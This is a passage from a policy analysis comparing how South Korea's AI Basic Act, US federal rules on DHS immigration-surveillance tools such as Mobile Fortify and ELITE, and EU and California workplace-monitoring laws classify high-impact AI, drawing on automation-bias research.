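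Even if the bill passed, the company could dispute whether the effect was significant. The manager has dismissed nobody, so an assessor who counted adverse decisions would find none, and the ministry's criteria of severity and frequency are easier to apply to events than to fear. An assessor could still call the effect significant, because the criteria also include the extent of a risk and the consequences of an error. The Act allows assessors to consider unused power but doesn't require them to.

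If the Act did apply, workers would gain protections that counting injuries could not provide. The company would have to explain the scores, put a named person in charge of overseeing the system, and publish that person's contact details. The employer could still monitor every pause, but it would be harder to use the scores without accounting for them. At least as Ahn describes it, the bill adds a use to the list but doesn't change who counts as an operator, so an employer that builds its own software might still fall outside the Act.

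### Too weak, or too vague

Two Korean civil-society groups, the Progressive Network Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, produced the study by Chang and colleagues shortly after the National Assembly passed the Act. They object that the Act prohibits no uses of AI, defines the high-impact category narrowly, punishes violations too lightly, gives affected people inadequate rights and remedies, and exempts defence and national security.

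Because the Act prohibits no AI systems, even the worst high-impact system is lawful under it if the operator completes the required paperwork, although another law may forbid the system. The Act also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, which matters more in the example used for California, a government that reads everyone's messages. That programme could fall outside the Act however badly it affected basic rights. The government would have more trouble claiming the exemption if it used what it learned from the messages to refuse people public services.

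Chung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, shares the campaign groups' complaint about remedies. Chung told the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress and compensation, but also wanted an assessment of the social and economic effects before legislators add rules. Other laws cover some of what the Act leaves out. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, points out that the Act required only a label on the sexualised images that people made with Grok. A separate law on sexual violence makes creating such images a crime punishable by prison.

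Businesses say they can't tell what the Act covers. In a December 2025 survey that Helen Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, called the term "AI operator" too broad and said its inconsistent use created legal uncertainty.

In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests, which Park (2026) describes in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* The federation's first concern was that a company using AI internally might have as many obligations as one selling AI to the public. Kang, whose example also involves in-house AI, worries instead that such a company might have none. Both outcomes are plausible because the law has no clear standard.

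The two sides are closer than they sound, because the federation asked for relief only for in-house AI that is not high-impact. It could therefore accept a clause stating that in-house loan screening counts as high-impact. Another of its requests is harder to reconcile with the interests of the people being judged. Operators of high-impact AI must now post the main points of their safeguards at their premises or online, leaving out trade secrets. The federation wants to replace this with a duty on developers to give the information to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses need it, but workers and loan applicants could lose one of the few documents they can consult.

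### Where the law stands in December 2026

The Act and its enforcement decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January. The ministry issued its guideline on deciding what is high-impact the same day and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. In March the ministry published a draft of a more detailed notice on operators' duties, which Park reported at the end of October was still not final.

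The largest fine is ₩30 million, about $20,000. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for it: failing to give notice, disobeying an order from the ministry, and, for certain foreign companies, failing to appoint a representative in Korea. A company that runs high-impact AI without a risk plan therefore risks a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct this. The duties already apply, but the government has promised at least a year without fines or investigations, until late January 2027 at the earliest.

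Legislators have amended the Act more than once. The main amendment, promulgated in January 2026, dealt mostly with matters other than high-impact AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* mentions a larger national AI committee, a definition of training data and a legal basis for research institutes. The amendment's provisions on public purchasing of AI and help for people who struggle to use it took effect in July. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that industry was then still asking about the criteria for high-impact AI.

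Jeon's bill was one of nine that members introduced between late June and early August, and all nine were still at an early stage in August. On 6 November the national AI committee decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It made an exception for defence and security, where the government will pursue separate legislation, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim, 2026).

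## US immigration enforcement: which surveillance tools count as "high-impact"

In US federal policy, high-impact AI is a category for the government's own systems. Each agency makes the initial classification of the AI it uses, much as a South Korean company does for its product. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has had to classify dozens of surveillance tools. Two of its branches, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), can stop, detain and deport people who may never learn how DHS classified the software involved.

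### The federal definition

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued the current rules in April 2025 as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. The rules cover most of the government but exempt AI in national security systems, and their requirements for high-impact AI don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

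AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

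An AI use can count as high-impact even if it injures nobody, however few people it affects. OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The law enforcement category includes identifying suspects, matching faces and fingerprints, monitoring social media and tracking people's location. Another category covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country.

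M-25-21 replaced the rules that OMB had issued in March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10. The earlier memo had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with extra duties for the first | A single class, "high-impact" |
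| Privacy and liberty | Names human autonomy and unlawful surveillance as examples | Gives no examples |
| When the presumption applies | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome of a listed activity | The AI is a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed category |
| Who can set it aside | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
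| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable, but not in criminal investigations | Not required |

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) emphasise that the range of systems covered stayed largely the same between the two memos, as did the rule that an agency must meet the minimum safeguards or stop using the AI. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, and so has some stake in its legacy, but the texts support this reading. The two authors interpret the loss of individual notice and the opt-out as a move from personal rights towards managing risk.

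The 2024 memo named human autonomy as a protected interest, which neither California's definition nor South Korea's does. It also presumed that time-on-task tracking and workplace surveillance affected rights. The 2025 list drops both but keeps hiring, promotion and dismissal in federal jobs. If a federal agency ran the warehouse software from the earlier sections, the software would have been on the 2024 list because it records workers' pauses. Under the 2025 list, someone would have to show that its scores were a principal basis for decisions such as dismissal.

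OMB also used the words "principal basis" in 2024, but the current administration weakened the presumption for listed tools. In 2024 a listed tool fell under the presumption if it significantly influenced the outcome, and the agency then had to rebut it. The 2025 wording presumes that a listed tool is high-impact only if it is a principal basis for a decision, which is usually the point in dispute.

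The 2025 definition of high-impact AI is broader in one respect than the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI, because it doesn't require a decision "concerning a specific individual or entity". Software that picks out a neighbourhood for a raid therefore fits the newer wording more easily.

### Duties, waivers and the April deadline

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment that covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train its operators, provide human oversight and take feedback from users and the public. People affected by its decisions must, "when appropriate", be able to get a timely human review and to appeal.

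Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where feasible.

The chief AI officer can also waive a duty for a particular system if a written risk assessment finds that the duty would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

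An agency needs a risk assessment to be excused from one of the duties for high-impact systems, but it can avoid all of them with a written explanation of why a presumed high-impact system isn't high-impact. An official documents that decision and notifies the chief AI officer, who gives the documentation to OMB only on request. The agency should publish a summary and justification in either case.

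### Mobile Fortify

Federal agencies publish annual inventories of the AI they use. DHS released its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026, and law enforcement was the most common use, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS listed as high-impact and almost as many, 46, that it listed as "presumed high-impact but determined not". DHS listed another 108 as not high-impact.

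Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people, was among the 51. According to its inventory entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, the app captures a face, fingerprints or an identity document and sends the images to CBP. CBP's systems compare them with government records and return possible matches with biographical information. CBP runs the matching models, and its supplier is the technology company NEC. ICE does not own the models and did not test them.

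DHS gave the app's start date as 20 May 2025, nearly seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21. Eight months later, DHS's entry for the app listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the independent review as "in-progress". ICE was also still working on monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. DHS wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during the assessment.

Officers had already used the app for eight months, so testing it at that point could hardly count as "pre-deployment." OMB also requires agencies to complete the impact assessment before deployment. DHS could have argued in January that it wasn't late, because the deadline for documenting the safeguards was still two months away. The high-impact label still had not prevented officers from using the app while the assessment was unfinished.

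DHS dated its next update 12 June and posted it in July, more than three months after the deadline. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Mobile Fortify was still listed as deployed and high-impact, and that DHS now said it had "sufficient monitoring protocols". The entry gave no monitoring results or error rate. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had happened between April and July with the tools that previously had no documented safeguards. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

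### ELITE

ICE began using ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool from the data company Palantir, on 7 June 2025. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a modest tool that uses large language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, which are often badly formatted. Officers review the leads, decide which to act on and share those with other offices.

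DHS listed ELITE as a tool presumed to be high-impact but determined not to be. DHS said that the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers check them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation.

Other accounts describe a more powerful tool. Drawing on internal ICE material, 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE can fill a map with potential deportation targets, compile a dossier on each person and give a confidence score for their current address. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) add in *From Records to Raids* that later reporting and an officer's sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses the tool to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many people with an immigration connection live. They think these accounts conflict with the department's description.

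Both could be true, because OMB applies its requirements only to the functions that use AI, not to the whole system. DHS says it uses language models in ELITE only to extract addresses. If ordinary software draws the map and a formula written by a programmer calculates the confidence score, OMB's definition of AI would exclude both. DHS could then classify ELITE by address extraction alone, its least alarming function. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that the public still lacks information about ELITE's data sources, accuracy and role in arrests, so outsiders can't tell whether DHS did this.

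The address may matter a good deal by itself. If a model reads 41 as 14 and nobody notices, officers may arrive at the wrong house. When officers are looking for a particular person, DHS can reasonably answer that the warrant gives the reason for the arrest, that officers use the address only to find the person, and that they can check it against the original document in a minute. This answer works less well if officers use thousands of extracted addresses to choose a neighbourhood, because they can't easily check them all and the pattern of addresses is their reason for going there.

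ELITE falls outside the high-impact category. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that new ICE recruits could use the tool before they had passed background checks, and that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for it. Privacy law applies to ELITE whatever its classification under M-25-21, so in principle it could protect people when the high-impact rules don't apply, but without the published assessment the public couldn't see whether it did.

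### Entries that changed status

DHS kept ELITE's classification in the June update but changed several others. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions.

| Tool | Change since January | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | From high-impact to "determined not" | None, and CBP erased the completed safeguard entries |
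| Consular Consolidated Database, which checks visa applicants' faces for fraud | From high-impact to "determined not" | It works as an advanced search, not as a principal basis |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but DHS described its safeguards |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | From deployed back to pilot | None, and ICE removed the safeguard entries |
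| Hurricane Score (ICE), which rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond | Retired after seven years | None |
| AI-assisted résumé screening (ICE) | Retired within months | None |

The licence plate tool had been operating since September 2025. Moving it back to a pilot after the April deadline could exempt it from the minimum safeguards if ICE actually limited its scale and duration. FedScoop found nothing in the inventory explaining the move.

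ICE gave no reason for retiring the two tools, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of the safeguards or because the tools didn't work well. Both were high-impact, so the deadline may have prompted the agency to drop systems it couldn't justify, which is how M-25-21 should work. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed instead that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE in the way it intended.

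### When a person checks the output

For most of the 46 tools it took out of the high-impact category, DHS gave similar reasons, saying that the AI supports a decision but a person makes it. OMB partly allows for this in a footnote to M-25-21, which says that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. But OMB also states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Human review can therefore count against a high-impact label, but it isn't enough by itself to rule one out.

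OMB's phrase is "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one, and an officer's judgement and a face match could both qualify. In its entry on ELITE, DHS first uses OMB's phrase but concludes that the AI is not "a primary basis for enforcement actions". The change in wording could suggest a stricter test, in which AI counts only if it outranks the other evidence.

In the federal personnel office's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) advises agencies to judge whether human review is enough by asking what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision. If an official reads an applicant's documents, compares them with the job requirements and records a conclusion based on them, Kupor does not generally consider an AI summary of those documents a principal basis for the decision. The summary becomes a principal basis if the official approves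 it without checking the documents, and the agency must then apply the safeguards.

Kupor is stricter about recommendations to reject someone. An official whose written reasons only repeat the AI's has not made an independent decision. The record has to show the official's own judgement, and a statement that a human reviewed the output does not prove that. The Korean science ministry similarly asks how much people actually intervene.

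In the memo, Kupor urges agencies to adopt AI and warns that waiting may be harming recruitment. In his view, even software that scores and ranks candidates can avoid the high-impact label if an official reviews and certifies the results and meets further conditions. The demand for a documented record is more telling because it comes from an office that wants more AI in government.

The guidance covers hiring, and DHS doesn't have to follow it for immigration enforcement. But by its standard, the public case for ELITE is incomplete. DHS says that officers review and validate the leads, but its entry omits how often they reject one, what they compare it with and what they write down. The department may have records of this. If officers check each address against the warrant and note the result, ELITE's address extraction should pass Kupor's test.

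In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), a researcher at the legal group Democracy Forward, rejects the idea that a person can review an AI output independently of its influence. Froude argues that an officer can't disregard an output after seeing it, and that the output already includes some information and leaves out the rest.

Froude's best example is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which scans the border for people and alerts agents. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because it only reports that something it was trained to detect is present. But agents can't watch the entire border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents reviewing the alerts can dismiss false alarms but won't learn about people the tower missed. If the software detects people more reliably on some routes than on others, agents will stop more people on those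 routes, even if every alert is correct.

Froude's more general claim is too broad. If any influence on an officer made an output a principal basis, a spelling checker used on a case file might qualify, and OMB's definition would no longer help agencies choose which systems need the most attention. The test should be how much a reviewer's decision depends on the output, which experiments can help measure.

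### How far people defer to machine advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. These volunteers missed events that the aid failed to flag, and did worse than those without it. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though fully reliable instruments contradicted them. The missed events resemble the problem with the surveillance tower, because people who rely on alerts search less for themselves.

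John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin tested something closer to Mobile Fortify in their 2020 paper *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, and first showed some of them an earlier verdict on whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Those volunteers' ratings shifted towards the verdict. They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, so they had evidently looked at the faces, but the verdict changed how much resemblance they needed to see before calling a pair a match. An officer might therefore examine a suggested match carefully and still accept it too easily.

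The label had the same effect whether the volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc similarly found that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. People can also be too sceptical of machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had performed better.

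The evidence shows that advice can change a reviewer's judgement even when the reviewer is paying attention, which undermines the argument that a human check makes an output unimportant. It doesn't show that officers will obey whatever appears on a screen. None of these experiments involved immigration officers, who have training and experience that most volunteers lack. Officers may also have less time, and may be dealing with someone who is frightened or trying to leave.

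DHS could measure how ELITE's leads affect officers' decisions by giving two groups of officers the same case files, one with the leads and one without, and comparing which addresses they chose to visit. It could also plant wrong addresses among the leads and count how many the officers caught. Catching nearly all of them would be good evidence that officers review the output independently, while catching few would make it hard to deny that the output was a "principal basis" for their decisions, in OMB's phrase. Such tests would be a much better way to apply that phrase than a paragraph of justification, and they would cost little compared with the system itself.

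Even a well-designed test would miss some effects of surveillance, because OMB's definition requires an output that leads to a decision or action. Froude mentions agents who photograph protesters and observers without permission, using an app that can identify them. Someone who skips a protest to avoid being photographed has been affected by the app, though it has produced no output about them. The definition explicitly covers civil liberties and privacy, but it can still miss a tool's power to deter people it is never used on.

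### Who checks the classification

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only five agencies gave comprehensive information about each use of AI in their 2022 inventories, while 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO later found that DHS did not verify whether the systems on its list were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries GAO checked was not AI.

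In February 2026, GAO found that the new DHS inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. This was an improvement, but the auditors checked whether the information was there and did not establish whether the tools were accurate or what effects they had. "In-progress" can be a valid answer to a question about an impact assessment, and a justification in the inventory can still be wrong.

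The inventory may also be incomplete. According to EconoTimes, an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses of AI that DHS had left out of its public reporting without formal justification. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the current administration's minimal standards.

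One argument for letting the agency classify its own tools is that it knows how officers use them, while an outside body would need access to sensitive operations to judge them better. DHS has more than 200 uses of AI, so a regulator that examined each one would need a large staff. The department also doesn't always choose the convenient classification. It accepted the high-impact label for Mobile Fortify and raised Answer Engine to that level without anyone publicly forcing it to.

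Agencies have an interest in finding that their own tools aren't high-impact, and M-25-21 does little to counter it. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and looks only at systems the agency has already classified as high-impact. Nobody outside the agency has to approve removing a system from the category. M-24-10 left the decision with the agency too, but the chief AI officer had to make it personally and send OMB the evidence within 30 days. Restoring that rule would require no new regulator. OMB could also refuse to recognise a downgrade without a published reason, which Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the minimum standard.

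DHS has moved in the other direction. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a revised department directive took effect in September 2026. The directive keeps a ban on using AI for improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans. Bowman told Wilkinson that requirements that can be waived this way aren't real rules, and that the officer needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices and doesn't have to notify Congress or the public.

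A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it can't simply cancel the duties OMB imposes. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that a competent officer could explain away any conflict. The department's own ban on mass monitoring is easier to waive because M-25-21 has no equivalent. Also in September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. ICE says it will assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive.

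## Workplace monitoring: Europe classifies systems, California bans practices

DHS must publish a list of its AI tools, but private employers rarely have to, even though their software monitors far more people. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software that instructs, monitors, evaluates, rewards or disciplines workers. The EU and California both regulate parts of it even when no one has been hurt. The EU's AI Act mainly classifies systems by purpose and sets duties for the riskier purposes, while California's 2026 laws mainly ban specific employer practices.

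### From a scanner to a warning

Much of the data comes from equipment that workers need for the job. In a warehouse, a worker scans each item before packing it, so the scanner's log shows the time of every scan and the length of every gap. The software scores the worker by comparing the log with a target.

Suppose the target is 100 items an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour shift, and a worker is on course for 752, a score of 94%. If the worker then spends ten extra minutes in the toilet, they pack about 16 fewer items and finish on 92%. If the company warns anyone who scores below 93%, this worker gets a warning. A manager may review it first, or the software may send it automatically. Several warnings can lead to dismissal. The software may recommend it, or a manager may cite the scores to justify it.

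The worker sees the warning but often not the rules behind it, such as how long a gap counts as idleness or whether a broken scanner is an excuse. The company can also raise the cut-off from 93% to 95% overnight, so that workers who barely met the old one have to work faster.

The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses of such software. Four give instructions, for example by setting shifts or allocating tasks. Seven monitor workers, for example by tracking their speed, location, fatigue or tone on phone calls. The last four set targets, reward good work, punish poor work and rank workers on a leaderboard. Many companies use only one or two of these, and a program that only sets rotas is very different from the systems used in warehouses.

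### How common it is, and how workers fare

The OECD surveyed employers in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024. Mid-level managers in workplaces with at least 20 people answered for 6,047 firms.

| Firms using software to | United States | Four European countries |
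|---|---|---|
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 79% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |

More than three-quarters of US firms used at least ten of the fifteen kinds of tool, while European firms typically used three to five. Every kind was less common among Japanese firms. Forty percent had at least one, and 1% used one to sanction workers.

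These figures are more than two years old, and they measure how many firms use the software rather than how many workers it covers. A company with one scheduling program counts as an adopter whether the program covers ten employees or all of them. Managers may also be less willing to admit to automated punishment in countries where laws or unions discourage it, though underreporting alone can't explain a gap of 67% to 4%.

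Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The OECD's own brief lists regulation as only one possible reason firms avoid the more intrusive tools, alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and negotiation between them. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of these factors. It suggests that European rules restrain employers, but it doesn't identify which rules.

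*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, uses a 2024 survey that put the questions to employees instead. Of the EU employees surveyed, 19% said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one determined their hours.

Employees under algorithmic management reported higher demands of almost every kind and more job strain, meaning demands that exceed the worker's resources for meeting them. Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Monitored employees who were also under strain reported slightly more exhaustion and work-family conflict, and slightly less engagement, than one would expect from adding the two factors together. Automated scheduling seemed, if anything, to soften the effects of strain slightly.

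These findings are all associations. They don't show that the software exhausted anyone, because employers may install monitoring in jobs that were already intense. A study that followed the same workers before and after their employer introduced the software would be much better evidence of cause.

Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that some forms of digital monitoring and management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost exclusively in central and eastern member states. The results were generally neutral in western member states. They argue that labour-market institutions in the west prevent these harms. That is plausible, though the two groups of countries also differ in wealth and industry.

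An injury count could eventually include some of this, since employees under algorithmic management also reported more physical risks to Eurofound, but it would not include exhaustion or conflict at home.

The most recent figures come from a Eurobarometer poll that the European Commission published in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies polled used AI or algorithmic management. Of those users, 36% monitored performance or productivity with it, or about 15% of all companies polled. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. Several legal protections cover only decisions that no human takes part in, so they apply to very little of what these companies do.

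### The warehouse software under the AI Act

Suppose the warehouse is near Lyon and a software company supplies the scoring system. The AI Act applies only if the system is AI, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The 94% score in the example above comes from simple division, so the program that calculates it is probably not AI. If the supplier trains a model on thousands of past shifts to predict which workers will fall behind, that model is AI. A worker might not be able to tell whether the division or the model produced the warning.

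The OECD points out that algorithmic management tools are not necessarily AI, so laws like the AI Act cover only some of them. Stan reports that most are not AI. An employer could therefore avoid the Act by choosing a simpler program that isn't AI. Workers could at least check a simple calculation more easily than a trained model, but the employer would have just as much power over them either way.

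If the system is AI, the next step is to check Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its employment entry includes systems used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, allocate tasks by personal traits, or make decisions on promotion and dismissal. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines on the list classify a system by the purpose its supplier intends, judged partly by its sales material and instructions. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk classification with a disclaimer forbidding high-risk uses if its advertising encourages them. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators will probably follow them.

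The EU's entry applies without proof that the software hurt a worker, or even that a manager acted on a score, so it also covers the warehouse that has never dismissed anyone. South Korea's law requires a significant effect and the US federal policy requires a decision or action, so the EU's entry is better suited than either to power that an employer holds but has not used.

The draft guidelines may weaken this. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the guidelines' key factors for employment systems are whether a system could limit access to job opportunities or lead to a risk of discrimination. Software that pushes all workers equally hard might do neither. But Annex III itself contains no such condition, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final ruling on its meaning.

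A supplier can still use the filter in Article 6(3), which releases a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has four alternative conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting shift records into a standard format.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by correcting the grammar of a written appraisal.
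- It detects patterns or departures from them in earlier decisions, such as a supervisor who marks more harshly than before, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, perhaps by filing the documents that a manager will read.

The supplier applies the filter to its own product, but it can't use the filter to give the warehouse software the kind of escape that DHS found for its surveillance tools. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data-protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, with performance at work as the first example.

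A system that scores individual workers is therefore high-risk, even if the supplier thinks it plays only a small part in decisions. It remains high-risk if a manager makes the final decision, because under the draft guidelines human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. A system that scores only whole teams might not profile anyone, although a manager could easily work out who was slow in a team of three.

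Now suppose the supplier adds a feature to the workers' headsets that detects frustration in their voices. The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has applied since February 2025 and is one of a few outright bans in the Act, along with one on some kinds of manipulation. It covers only emotions inferred from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to a program that detects frustration in typed messages. A recital also treats tiredness and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban doesn't stop employers from monitoring drivers for drowsiness.

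The scoring model is classified as high-risk, but the main duties for that category do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems like this one. Employers will then have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system and assign competent people to oversee it. Workers will be able to demand an explanation of certain decisions that rely on it. The company will still be free to set any target it likes as long as it follows the procedures.

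### What other EU laws add

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not software is AI, so it covers the simple division too. It requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than they need. A regulator might well object to an employer keeping a permanent record of every pause.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Only 2% of companies fully automate decisions, but the restriction may apply more widely. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders "draw strongly" on. If courts apply that reasoning to employment, the rule might still cover the warehouse scores when a manager reviews them but regularly follows them.

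The GDPR does less to regulate the work itself. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data-protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. A company could log only the data it needs, delete it promptly, show each worker their own file, and still set the target at 120 items an hour.

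The Platform Work Directive addresses the problem more directly. It covers people who find work through apps for deliveries, taxi rides and similar jobs. In a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of participating online platform workers reported constant time tracking. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the directive's rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

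Beyond its procedural rules, the directive bars platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state and from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. Only a human may decide to close an account or end a contract. These rules apply to automated systems in general, so a platform can't avoid them by using software too simple to count as AI. The ban on undue pressure applies even if no one has become ill, although regulators and courts will have to decide how much pressure is "undue".

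Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and on that day the Commission was still urging them to do it fully. The directive leaves out nearly everyone in conventional jobs. For example, a courier who works through an app can have a human review a decision to block their account, but the directive doesn't cover the warehouse employee who packs the parcels.

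The Commission intends to fill this gap with a Quality Jobs Act that includes a chapter on algorithmic management, but it had not proposed the Act by the end of November 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped to adopt it in early December. On 5 December, the Commission's web page *Future of Work in Europe* still described consultations with employers and unions.

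A new law could take years to apply after it is proposed. The Commission proposed the platform directive in December 2021, and the deadline for applying it came five years later. The OECD draws on the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) to list options for the new law, such as a right to know about the software and bans on collecting certain data. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks to workers' autonomy as well as their health, and to suspend systems that prove harmful. They would apply these duties to all technologies, so cruder programs would no longer have an advantage.

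### What California enacted

At the end of September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of laws on AI at work. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, counts four. SB 947 deals with automated discipline and dismissal, AB 1883 with reading emotions and brain signals, AB 1331 with surveillance of private areas, and SB 951 with layoffs caused by AI.

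CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text of the law, which applies from 1 July 2027. The law covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. This definition is broader than the EU's definition of AI and probably includes the simple warehouse program. But the law excludes calculators, and an employer could argue that calculating a percentage falls under that exclusion.

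SB 947 forbids employers from using such a system to break labour, safety or civil-rights law, to infer protected traits such as race or religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. A 2021 California law already bans warehouse quotas that stop people from using the toilet. An employer whose software enforced such a quota could now be breaking both laws.

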